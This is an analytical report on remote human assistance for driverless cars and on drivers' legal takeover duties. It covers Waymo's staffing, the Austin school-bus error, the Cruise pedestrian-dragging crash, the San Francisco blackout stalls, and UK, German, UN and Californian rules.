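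Most companies said more detail would help their competitors. Nuro also cited security and privacy. Only Motional stated plainly that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss, while Zoox referred Markey to its public crash reports.

Waymo treats its ratio of workers to vehicles as confidential, but it published both totals. In February 2026 it had about 70 workers on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. This average doesn't show how many requests can arrive at once, which affects whether staff become overloaded.

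About half of Waymo's remote workers were in the Philippines. They must hold a Philippine driving licence and receive training in American road rules, but Markey's office objects that this is no substitute for passing a US driving test. The objection has some force for workers who interpret signs and signals, but much less for those who check whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Waymo reserves its most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions and talking to the police, for a team based entirely in the United States.

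The companies also differ in how long they expect people to concentrate. Aurora's shifts last 12 hours. May Mobility's last seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company gave error rates, so we can't tell what difference the breaks make.

### When advice isn't enough

Sometimes a person can see how to move a stranded vehicle, but the ADS can't find a way it calculates to be safe. With remote assistance, the vehicle then stays where it is, because the ADS makes the final decision. Remote driving lets the person make that decision instead.

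Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that says its staff may drive a car remotely. They may take over only when every other option has failed and the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and they can then drive it at up to 10 mph. According to Tesla's letter, direct control must begin from a standstill, and the system checks the connection first. Tesla allows this so that a remote worker can move a badly placed car at once instead of leaving it there until a police officer or Tesla employee arrives.

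The speed limit makes the delay easier to manage. A car at 10 mph would travel about 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, compared with 4 metres at 30 mph. Even 1.3 metres could be too far beside a pedestrian, though it is tolerable on an empty road. Tesla did not say how long its delay is.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool for cars that have stopped partly in a fast lane beside the shoulder. A specially trained worker can use it to prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. The worker would be deciding that the car should move and roughly where, which is close to driving even though she does not turn a wheel. At 2 mph, the car covers less than half a metre during a half-second round-trip signal delay.

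A 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD supports Waymo's description of what its remote workers usually do. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance site and found that Waymo followed an industry guideline separating assistance from driving. The audit shows what kind of help the workers give, but not how often the cars would be stuck without it.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

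Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"

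A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash. This happened two months after Waymo had finished installing software meant to stop its cars from passing school buses.

The situation was familiar to a person, since American drivers learn the rule for school buses, and the morning was clear and dry. The NTSB's account doesn't describe what was on the worker's screen, and in March 2026 the agency had not yet determined the probable cause. After the Waymo stopped, three cars drove past in the lane next to the bus, on the side facing the Waymo, and may have briefly hidden the stop arms. A fourth passed on the Waymo's other side before the worker answered. A person who began watching at that point might have taken the moving traffic as evidence that nobody had to stop.

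Markey's office asks whether the worker lacked a US licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. A missing US licence seems unlikely, because the Waymo staff with foreign licences worked overseas and this worker was in Michigan. A slow connection alone is also a weak explanation. The car was standing still and the bus's lights were flashing before and after the worker answered, so an image a fraction of a second old would still have shown them, unless something blocked the view.

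The wording of the question may have made the mistake harder to catch. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and a "No" doesn't reveal which one the worker was answering. The question also leaves out what the car will do next. A worker who is asked "May the car drive past this bus?" has more reason to think about children crossing the road.

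All seven companies assured Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, and his office says this case casts doubt on that. I think it shows that the check protects much better against bad advice about where things are than against bad advice about what they mean. An ADS can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because it detects the cyclist itself. In this case, the ADS asked about the bus because it needed help with exactly that point, so it had little independent knowledge with which to reject a wrong answer. Remote humans are there mainly to help with such questions of meaning.

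If the worker had wrongly answered "Yes", an empty car would have waited for a minute, whereas her incorrect "No" could have put a child in danger. A system could therefore stay stopped on the basis of one worker's answer, but ask a second worker before driving past a vehicle that might be a school bus.

We can't tell from one known error how often remote workers are wrong. Five of the six vehicles that passed this bus had human drivers, who made the same mistake even though they were at the scene. But Waymo's software had already chosen the safe action, and human advice replaced it with an illegal one.

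### Does the help show limited autonomy?

In a comment to Wired that Futurism repeats, Cummings argues that companies hide how often remote staff intervene because disclosure would show the public "how not-capable these systems really are". Markey's office likewise thinks that frequent reliance on people undermines the companies' claims of autonomy. It adds that a car that must pull over when it loses its connection evidently depends on that connection.

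Waymo replies that its workers give advice, which the ADS may use or reject, and that the car remains the driver throughout. It says the raw number of requests doesn't matter because its cars resolve most of them without help, and that requests per mile have fallen considerably. Miller (2026) defends the practice in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* by comparing it to a taxi driver radioing her dispatcher or a delivery driver phoning to ask about a loading zone, which nobody takes as proof that they can't drive. He adds that the alternatives are cars that either freeze or guess in confusing situations.

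Miller is right that asking for help is good design, but the comparison with a taxi driver depends on how often the vehicle calls. A taxi driver could radio for help once a week and still seem competent, but not at every set of roadworks. Miller himself faults the industry for preferring not to draw attention to its vehicles' calls for help.

The two sides are also partly discussing different abilities. A car may be able to stop safely without human help but unable to finish its trip. SAE's Level 4 requires only that the ADS perform the driving and the fallback, so Waymo can be right about who is driving and Cummings can still be right that the cars need people.

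The public figures are compatible with either view. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was then giving about 400,000 rides a week, so its staff could spend an average of at most 106 seconds on each ride. If an answer takes 20 seconds, workers would help 2.6 times per ride if they spent half their time answering, or about once every four rides if they spent 5% of it. Waymo's total also includes staff who arrange towing or check whether cars are clean, which would lower both results.

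Motional comes closest to publishing a trend. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%. The company attributes the change to better lane changing and avoidance. That is plausible, but the share would also have fallen if sessions about other problems had become far more common while the cars needed help with obstacles as often as before.

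To settle the dispute, we would need to know how many requests people answer per 1,000 miles, with questions about driving counted separately from questions about cleaning. We would also need to know how often an answer changes what the car does, because we learn little about the car's limits when a person confirms a plan it would have followed anyway.

The most useful figure would be the share of trips that would have ended in a blocked lane or a rescue if nobody had answered the vehicle's request for help. Waymo could estimate this by replaying recorded requests through its software without the human input. "Advice" would be a fair description of what remote staff provide if the share were one in 100,000, but at one in 20 the service would depend on them, even though they never steer the vehicles.

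Safety depends partly on how often remote workers are wrong and how many of their mistakes the ADS rejects. Suppose workers answer one request every 100 miles, or 40,000 requests in a week of 4 million miles. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and the ADS rejects nine out of ten wrong answers, the cars will act on about four mistakes a week. If the mistakes are mostly about what a scene means and the ADS rejects only one in ten, the cars will act on 36. Waymo's letter gives none of these rates, although the company logs and audits its sessions and could presumably calculate them.

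Waymo argues that such data would show its rivals how fast its engineering is progressing. That is probably true of a breakdown by city and type of problem, but less so of a single annual rate. Axios reports in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that a California law signed in September 2026 will expand what companies have to report and regulate where remote drivers work and how they are licensed, but most of its requirements do not apply until July 2028.

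## What happens when no human can help in time?

A driver may sleep through a takeover request, and a remote worker may be busy with other vehicles when a new request arrives. The ADS then has to act without human help, usually by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre that ends in a stable stop. Even stopping can require reasoning. A stationary car can't drive into anyone, but the ADS has to choose where to stop, and a good choice can depend on understanding the situation that it can't handle.

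### Three places to stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway when its ADS cannot continue the trip. It can brake in its lane, pull over onto the hard shoulder, or leave the motorway and park. With moderate braking, it stops in its lane after about nine seconds and 129 metres. If the next exit is 2 km away and the car slows to 60 km/h, it needs about two minutes to get there. A longer manoeuvre usually ends in a better place, but the ADS has to keep driving until then.

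| Where the car stops | For | Against | What the ADS has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Takes seconds and needs little steering | Others may hit it from behind, and it blocks the road, including for ambulances | Whether drivers behind can see it and stop |
| At the side of the road | Traffic can pass, and passengers can usually get out more safely | The car has to cross other people's paths, and there may be no space | Whether the space is free, and whether anyone is close to the car |
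| Off the road, such as in a car park | The car no longer obstructs traffic | The ADS has to drive for longer, perhaps with a fault | Whether the car can still drive safely and the route is open |

Cruise, a robotaxi company then mostly owned by General Motors, ranked its stops by how much of the car still worked, according to an investigation it filed with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). A car with a tolerable fault finished its trip and returned to the depot. A car with a more serious fault pulled over. If the car had lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. If it had lost all of that system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

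This order makes sense for faults, because a car with a failing computer shouldn't drive another 2 km. In a novel situation, however, every sensor and computer may be working, so a ranking based on faults allows the ADS its longest manoeuvres even if it has badly misread the scene.

The word "minimal" doesn't guarantee a good choice either, as Koopman notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). A fire chief told city councillors that in October 2025 a Waymo drove into a fire scene in Austin, reversed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water, according to The Austin Chronicle. The stuck car was stable, but it was in the firefighters' way.

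### A pedestrian under the car

Cruise's worst crash shows how pulling over can be more dangerous than staying put. The filing contains two reports on the crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing against her signal on the far side of the junction. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan. Its driver hit her at about 22 mph, throwing her into the Cruise car's path, and then fled.

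The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, about 0.8 seconds after she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman is more critical, because Exponent also calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. The worst mistake came after this impact.

| Time after the impact | Event |
|---|---|
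| 0 s | The software detects a collision but places it at the side of the car |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car sets off again to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 s | Her body resists the car's movement and a wheel spins |
| Within 5 s | Remote workers connect to the car |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations triggers another stop |
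| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

Cruise's software chose its response partly based on where the car had been hit. It used a full emergency stop for a severe frontal collision, but after this apparent side impact it chose an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road. To locate the impact, the software used the object's position just before contact. At that moment the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar, which detected only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the car when she was in front of it.

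The car was already in the outermost lane, so even an outermost lane stop should have left it where it was. But its map labelled the edge of the lane incorrectly, and the software didn't classify the car's position as a suitable place to stop. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the narrow sense.

The software had also stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian, but this did not affect the pull-over because, after a collision, it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person. Cruise's engineers had allowed for uncertainty about what the car had hit, but they had not allowed enough for uncertainty about the person's location.

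There was plenty of evidence that she was under the car. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the spinning wheel indicated that something was holding the car back. A driver who had seen a woman fall in front of the car, felt a bump and then lost sight of her could easily have worked out that she was underneath. Exponent writes that an attentive driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on.

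### Time to ask

The remote workers connected quickly, and one later described seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. But the car had begun to move again 0.05 seconds after it stopped, too soon for anyone to have answered a question.

However, nothing in the traffic forced the car to move so soon, and its software could have kept it in place until somebody had looked at the video. If a remote worker had taken 30 seconds to check, the car would have blocked one lane for that time. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision and stay still until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who may be under the car. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because of public criticism of earlier cars for blocking traffic.

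Koopman's rule is attractive because the ADS can follow it without interpreting the collision, but it would need exceptions. For example, a car that hits something on a railway crossing shouldn't wait there for an answer, so its ADS would still have to recognise the crossing and weigh the risk of moving against the risk of a train.

About eight minutes after the crash, emergency workers used the car's communication system to ask the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman. Remote help worked well at this point because the car was stationary and people at the scene could explain what they needed. A bystander had called the emergency services, and by Koopman's account there is no evidence that Cruise did.

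Cruise did not recover from the crash and the way it handled the aftermath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed state and federal regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video in those meetings but did not mention the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. The firm found no proof that the staff meant to mislead anyone. On 24 October, California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

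### Dark traffic lights across San Francisco

In the Cruise crash, the car moved before anyone could help. Two years later, Waymo cars in the same city waited for help that came too slowly.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. In a filing about the outage with the state utilities commission, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. In some cases a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and it stays where it is until it gets an answer.

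The cars had little trouble for the first few hours after the lights began to fail at noon. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and the remote workers fell behind. Cars waiting for answers stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back to the depot more quickly.

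At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of needing outside help. Waymo says these include stops for ordinary traffic and other causes, so we can't tell how many were caused by dark traffic lights. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to fetch it.

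The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. It also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, not cars, since one car can stop several times.

According to SFCTA, at least three of the cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and Waymos blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that a member of the city's emergency staff spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo. Waymo later told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency workers.

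Towing companies received many requests in a short time. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* cites an operator who says Waymo doesn't give rescuers a car's exact location, and they can spend up to an hour looking for it.

These cars' software has a suitable rule for a junction where the traffic lights are out, so a single such junction is not a novel situation for them. Waymo called the event a novel challenge because of its scale. The request for confirmation was a sensible precaution when one light failed, but it left cars standing in the road when hundreds failed.

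Waymo has made two changes to prevent a repeat. A spike in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an alert, so staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a whole area as without power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The second change seems more useful, because one person's judgement can replace hundreds of answers. But it works only if the cars face the same problem and the software already has a label for the event. If staff mark the wrong area, every car in it gets false information.

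### Seventy workers and 829 cars

A rough calculation with Waymo's 70 remote workers and 3,000 vehicles shows how quickly remote assistance can run out of people. The rates of help requests are assumed.

Suppose each vehicle asks for help once every two hours and a worker needs one minute to answer. The average number of busy workers is:

3,000 vehicles × 1 minute ÷ 120 minutes = 25

If the requests are independent, the number of busy workers varies with a standard deviation of about five, the square root of 25, so all 70 would almost never be busy at once.

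Now suppose that 829 vehicles are driving through a blackout and each needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. With no queue, each vehicle would ask once every six minutes, five for driving and one for the answer. Together they would send about 138 requests a minute, but 70 workers can answer only 70. The queue grows until vehicles spend so much time waiting that only 70 new requests arrive each minute. From then on, the average time between one vehicle's requests is:

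829 ÷ 70 ≈ 11.8 minutes

If we subtract five minutes for driving and one for the answer, each vehicle waits about 5.8 minutes for a worker.

| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that may ask for help | 3,000 | 829 |
| Time between requests without a queue | 2 hours | 6 minutes |
| Workers needed to keep up | 25 | 138 |
| Average wait for a worker | Almost none | 5.8 minutes |
| Vehicles waiting or receiving an answer | 25 | 479 |

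The blackout affects just over a quarter of the fleet but creates more than five times as much work as an ordinary day. More than half of the vehicles in the area are stopped at any given moment.

At these rates, the fleet would make 4,200 stops of over two minutes every hour, far more than the 1,593 Waymo actually recorded in 11 hours. Waymo's cars weren't all in the area at the same time, and they sent confirmation requests only in some cases. Workers may also need much less than a minute to check a dark junction.

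The result depends heavily on that last assumption. If each answer took less than about 28 seconds, 70 workers could keep up with all 829 vehicles with hardly any queue. But the rest of the fleet still needs help, and if 18 of the 70 workers stayed with those 2,171 vehicles, the wait in the blackout would rise from 5.8 to about 10 minutes. A company that has always answered within seconds may therefore have little warning before its cars begin to wait for minutes.

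The calculation for an ordinary day assumes that vehicles run into trouble independently, but novel events often affect many at once. A power cut, flood or earthquake can cause every car in the area to request help, so average demand is a poor guide to how many workers a company needs in its worst hour.

Human drivers also cause delays at dark junctions, but each of 829 ordinary taxis has its own driver who can judge when to go, so the taxis don't have to share the attention of 70 people.

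Waymo could keep more workers on standby, but nearly all of them would be idle on most days. It could also take cars off the road sooner. With 420 vehicles instead of 829, the 70 workers in this example could just about keep up. Parking the cars nearby would help most, because a car driving to a distant depot may have to cross more dark junctions and send more requests for help.

### An ambulance in Austin

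An emergency may also leave too little time for even one car to get help. Just before 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire in central Austin. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 were injured. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance.

The car had been picking up a passenger and was attempting a U-turn, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*. In a bystander's video, it is sideways across the road with the ambulance behind it. One man suggests getting into the car. He came up with this reasonable plan in seconds but had no way to carry it out.

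A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo. He got into the driver's seat about 30 seconds later. He then needed nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance had meanwhile taken another route, and city officials said the delay did not affect patient care.

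Minutes later, firefighters set up a corridor for ambulances and found four or five more Waymos blocking a nearby junction. Firefighters and police officers tried to wave the cars through for several minutes and several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after they contacted Waymo's remote staff. An Austin police lieutenant told councillors that such cars had been following traffic lights more reliably than officers' directions since July 2023, according to The Austin Chronicle.

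The people in the street understood the situation far better than any remote worker could have at first. They knew about the shooting, could see the ambulances and had a plan for the traffic. Stopping in the lane put the cars where the ambulances needed to go, though it might have been a cautious choice on a quiet night.

The city expects companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from a major emergency. They do this with a geofence, a boundary on the map that the cars may not cross. Like marking a blackout, setting a geofence lets one person decide for many cars. On 1 March, Waymo's geofence came late and covered a much smaller area than the city expected. Even if it had been set promptly, it would not have moved the cars already inside.

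### Police officers as roadside assistance

The Austin case was one of several. In a March 2026 investigation, *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*, TechCrunch identified at least six cases in which emergency workers had to move Waymos.

In August 2025, a fire stopped traffic on Interstate 280 in Redwood City. Highway patrol officers turned the other vehicles around, but a Waymo car could not turn around, even with remote assistance. A Waymo employee called 911 and asked for officers to drive the car away and arrange transport for the passenger. An officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026).

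Waymo has its own roadside assistance team and uses local towing companies, but it would not say how often emergency workers have to step in. At a hearing on 2 March, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, said these workers were becoming "a default roadside assistance" and called this untenable. Waymo agreed that the city relied on emergency workers too much. It told SFGATE that it lets them switch off the ADS because they asked to be able to, and that it doesn't want them to do it routinely.

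Waymo also said it had trained more than 30,000 emergency workers worldwide, including 1,000 in San Francisco through an online programme. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, objected that this sounded like a plan to make police and firefighters better at roadside assistance when Waymo should be doing more of the work itself.

Training can help, because an officer who has practised can follow a procedure he remembers, while one who has never opened a driverless car has to work it out during an emergency. But each company has its own vehicles and procedures, as police officials in four cities told the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), so officers may have to learn several. Training also doesn't give officers more time. The officer in Austin spent about a minute and a half getting into one car and moving it. At that rate, five cars would take him over seven minutes, and during a shooting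 he has more urgent work.

A company also has to verify that the person who wants to drive its car away is a police officer. In Dallas, a Waymo blocked emergency workers for more than three minutes after a fatal gas explosion, and a remote dispatcher reportedly prolonged the delay by asking an officer for identification. These details come from an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), so they need confirmation.

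Waymo says it has improved its ability to bring in more people during a crisis, but it gave no numbers and did not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. In the blackout example, it would need 68 more trained workers just to keep up. On 20 December, less than an hour passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend the service.

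## Do the duties the law gives people match what they can do?

A police officer who moves a stranded robotaxi is mostly doing the company a favour, but the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car has a legal duty to take over when the ADS issues a takeover request. The rules for this duty work fairly well when the driver doesn't respond, but less well when the driver responds quickly and then makes a mistake.

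### Ten seconds, then a stop

The international benchmark is *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), which has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads without pedestrians or cyclists where a barrier separates opposing traffic. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes by itself during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

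The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the steps are as follows.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and closes anything unrelated to driving on its own screens |
| By 4 s | Makes the warning stronger and adds vibration |
| Until the stop begins | Keeps driving, and may slow down |
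| 10 s at the earliest | Begins a minimal risk manoeuvre with hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
| After stopping | Switches the system off and stays put until somebody drives it |

After a severe fault, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

The ten seconds determine when the car may begin to stop by itself. They don't guarantee that the hazard is ten seconds away. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop in time even if the driver never responds. If the car keeps its speed *v* for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs:

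distance = 10*v* + *v*² ÷ 8

At 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second), this is about 524 metres.

For an unplanned event, the car does not have to issue the request until it detects the event. One of the regulation's examples is a load falling from a lorry, which is similar to the spilled timber. The ADS detected the timber from 300 metres away at 100 km/h. If the car kept its speed for ten seconds, it would be 22 metres from the timber and too close to stop. But the regulation also requires the system to be able to stop for a blocked lane, so the car would have to start braking after about seven seconds, whether or not the driver was ready.

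This fits the evidence quite well. Drivers usually make their first input within about three seconds but need much longer to understand the traffic, and a car that stops by itself gives them that time.

The system can ask the driver to take over only if it recognises the problem. The regulation requires the system to recognise every situation in which the driver has to take over, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation in advance. It defines even an unplanned event as one that is unknown in advance but very likely to happen. A manufacturer can list roadworks and fallen loads, but it cannot list a situation that none of its engineers has thought of.

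Where the regulation sets no specific test for avoiding a collision, it requires the system to reduce the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. This standard is sensible but hard to verify, because examiners can only test situations they have thought of.

### What driver monitoring can check

The car must also check that somebody is able to respond. It issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles her seat belt. It counts her as available only if it has detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. Otherwise it warns her, and it issues a takeover request after at most 15 seconds of warning.

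A driver could give two such signs and then immediately fall asleep. In the slowest permitted case, the system detects this after 30 seconds, warns her for 15 and waits another 10 before it begins to stop the car. At 130 km/h, the car travels almost 2 km in those 55 seconds. The delay is acceptable as long as the ADS can handle the road. Manufacturers may set shorter times.

When the driver takes the wheel in response to a request, the system checks whether she is attentive before it switches off. She counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or has turned her head towards the driving task. The 21 drivers who hit an obstacle on a test track while looking at it would presumably have passed this check. Monitoring can show that a driver is awake and facing the right way, but not that she has understood what the cones mean or what her car is about to do.

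Germany's Road Traffic Act allows a Level 3 driver to turn away from the road, but she must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system requests it. She must also take over without a request if obvious circumstances show that the system is no longer working within its intended conditions. This second duty is reasonable when a tyre bursts, but if the ADS has misinterpreted a closed lane, whether it is reasonable depends on how much a court thinks a driver who was allowed to read should have noticed.

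### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also determines when a driver can be guilty of an offence. While an authorised feature drives the car, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge". The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains that this person must be awake, sober and licensed, but does not have to watch the road. They may use the car's built-in screen but not a mobile phone. The takeover experiments support this distinction, because drivers holding a device took over more than a second later.

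Suppose the woman approaching the timber is a user-in-charge with a transition period of ten seconds. The second part of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), gives her immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives.

| What happens | Her legal position |
|---|---|
| The car drives and issues no request | Immune |
| The request has come, and the car is still driving within the ten seconds | Immune |
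| She takes control after three seconds | Responsible as the driver from then on, with some protection for the results of what the car did earlier |
| Ten seconds pass and she has not taken over | No longer immune, unless the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with her lack of response |

The case in the third row is awkward because a driver who takes the wheel after three seconds loses her immunity seven seconds sooner than one who does nothing. She keeps some protection if the car had already caused the problem, for example by steering towards the verge, but only if her own driving meets the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". A court could treat her having been reading three seconds earlier as one of those circumstances. Lu's participants still made mistakes after watching the traffic for nine seconds, so a mistake after three is weak evidence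 of carelessness.

To claim immunity, the driver must also prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended after a valid request. She would probably need the car's data to do this. But if she claims that the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

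The length of the transition period has not been settled. The Act requires it to be long enough for the user-in-charge "to prepare to assume, and assume, control". The Department for Transport describes a more ambitious purpose, which is to give the user-in-charge time to regain situation awareness. The department calls ten seconds a de facto international benchmark but notes that the Act sets no figure. Ten seconds is ample for most drivers to take the wheel but, judging by Lu's clips, probably too short for them to regain full awareness.

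In the same document, the department asked for evidence on how safely drivers resume control and whether they need special training. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that the call closed in March 2026 and that the government had not yet published a response. Parliament created the role before the department had gathered this evidence, but there is still time to use it because the government can't authorise any self-driving car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the draft sets the standard at that of a careful and competent human driver, and consultation on the rest of the framework should follow around the turn of the year. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* puts full implementation in the second half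 of 2027.

Until then, nobody in Britain has this immunity. Since 3 September 2026, Uber passengers in London have been able to book cars that run on software from the British company Wayve, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The law firm Anthony Gold, in *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), considers it unsettled who is legally driving. A 2018 Act makes insurers compensate people injured by a car that is driving itself, but the firm thinks it probably doesn't apply here because the safety driver has to monitor the car. An injured person might then have to prove that somebody was negligent, and the safety driver is an obvious person to accuse.

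### Duties at a distance

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch it off and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the whole journey.

The procedure suits the case of the fallen tree beside a solid line. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first reach a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data she needs to judge it. She must approve the manoeuvre if the data let her assess the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The vehicle must not carry out any manoeuvre that would put people at risk.

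Of the legal duties described here, this one is closest to the reasoning of the driver at the tree. While the vehicle is standing still, the supervisor decides whether it is safe to break a rule to get past. But as with other remote help, the vehicle first has to recognise that it has a problem. A supervisor who mostly approves proposals could also make the same kind of mistake as the Waymo worker who answered "No" about the school bus.

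Britain puts the equivalent duty on a licensed operator, usually a company. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act's objective is to make the operator responsible for detecting problems as well as responding to them. This task is broader than that of Waymo's remote workers, who wait for the cars to send requests. An operator could do it partly with software, such as an alarm that sounds when many cars stop in the same district.

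A duty to detect problems is more reasonable for a company than for a driver, because a company can hire more people or take cars off the road when it can't keep up. Anyone who avoids the scheme by using a driverless vehicle without an authorised system and a licensed operator can be imprisoned for two years, or for life if the vehicle kills someone.

California also puts most of the burden on companies. Under Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law whose main requirements apply from July 2026, a company with driverless cars must keep a telephone line for emergency workers and fit each car with a device that lets them speak to remote staff. Police can issue a notice of non-compliance to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule. When emergency officials close off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

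A person can realistically mark an area on a map in two minutes. A two-minute deadline would have helped in Austin, where Waymo's geofence came late. But the deadline applies only to the company's instruction, and an officer may still have to drive away a car that can't follow that instruction. The state's new rules for remote drivers mostly don't apply yet.

Other governments were still working on their rules in 2026. In January, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation for ADSs in general, with a vote planned for June. The draft relies heavily on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives in early 2026, would also require manufacturers to prepare one. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for trials on specified roads at up to 50 and 80 km/h. Companies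 run these cars, so the first people in China with the duty to take over are not ordinary owners.

### What the system demands and what the driver has

In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how automation changes what a driver needs. They used driving-test standards, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and advanced driving courses to list the skills, rules and knowledge-based behaviours that a European who has just passed her driving test needs. They then estimated how many of these remain at each SAE level.

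| | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 128 | 114 | 114 to 43 | 40 to 0 |
| Rules | 254 | 250 | 250 to 66 | 51 to 29 |
| Knowledge-based behaviours | 65 | 81 | 81 to 34 | 0 or unknown |

Level 2 automation takes over some of the driver's skill-based and rule-based behaviours but adds 16 knowledge-based ones. The driver has to understand which tasks the system performs, work with it, and judge when it is safe to do something else. The Level 3 figures are higher for a system that works only in traffic jams than for one that works almost everywhere.

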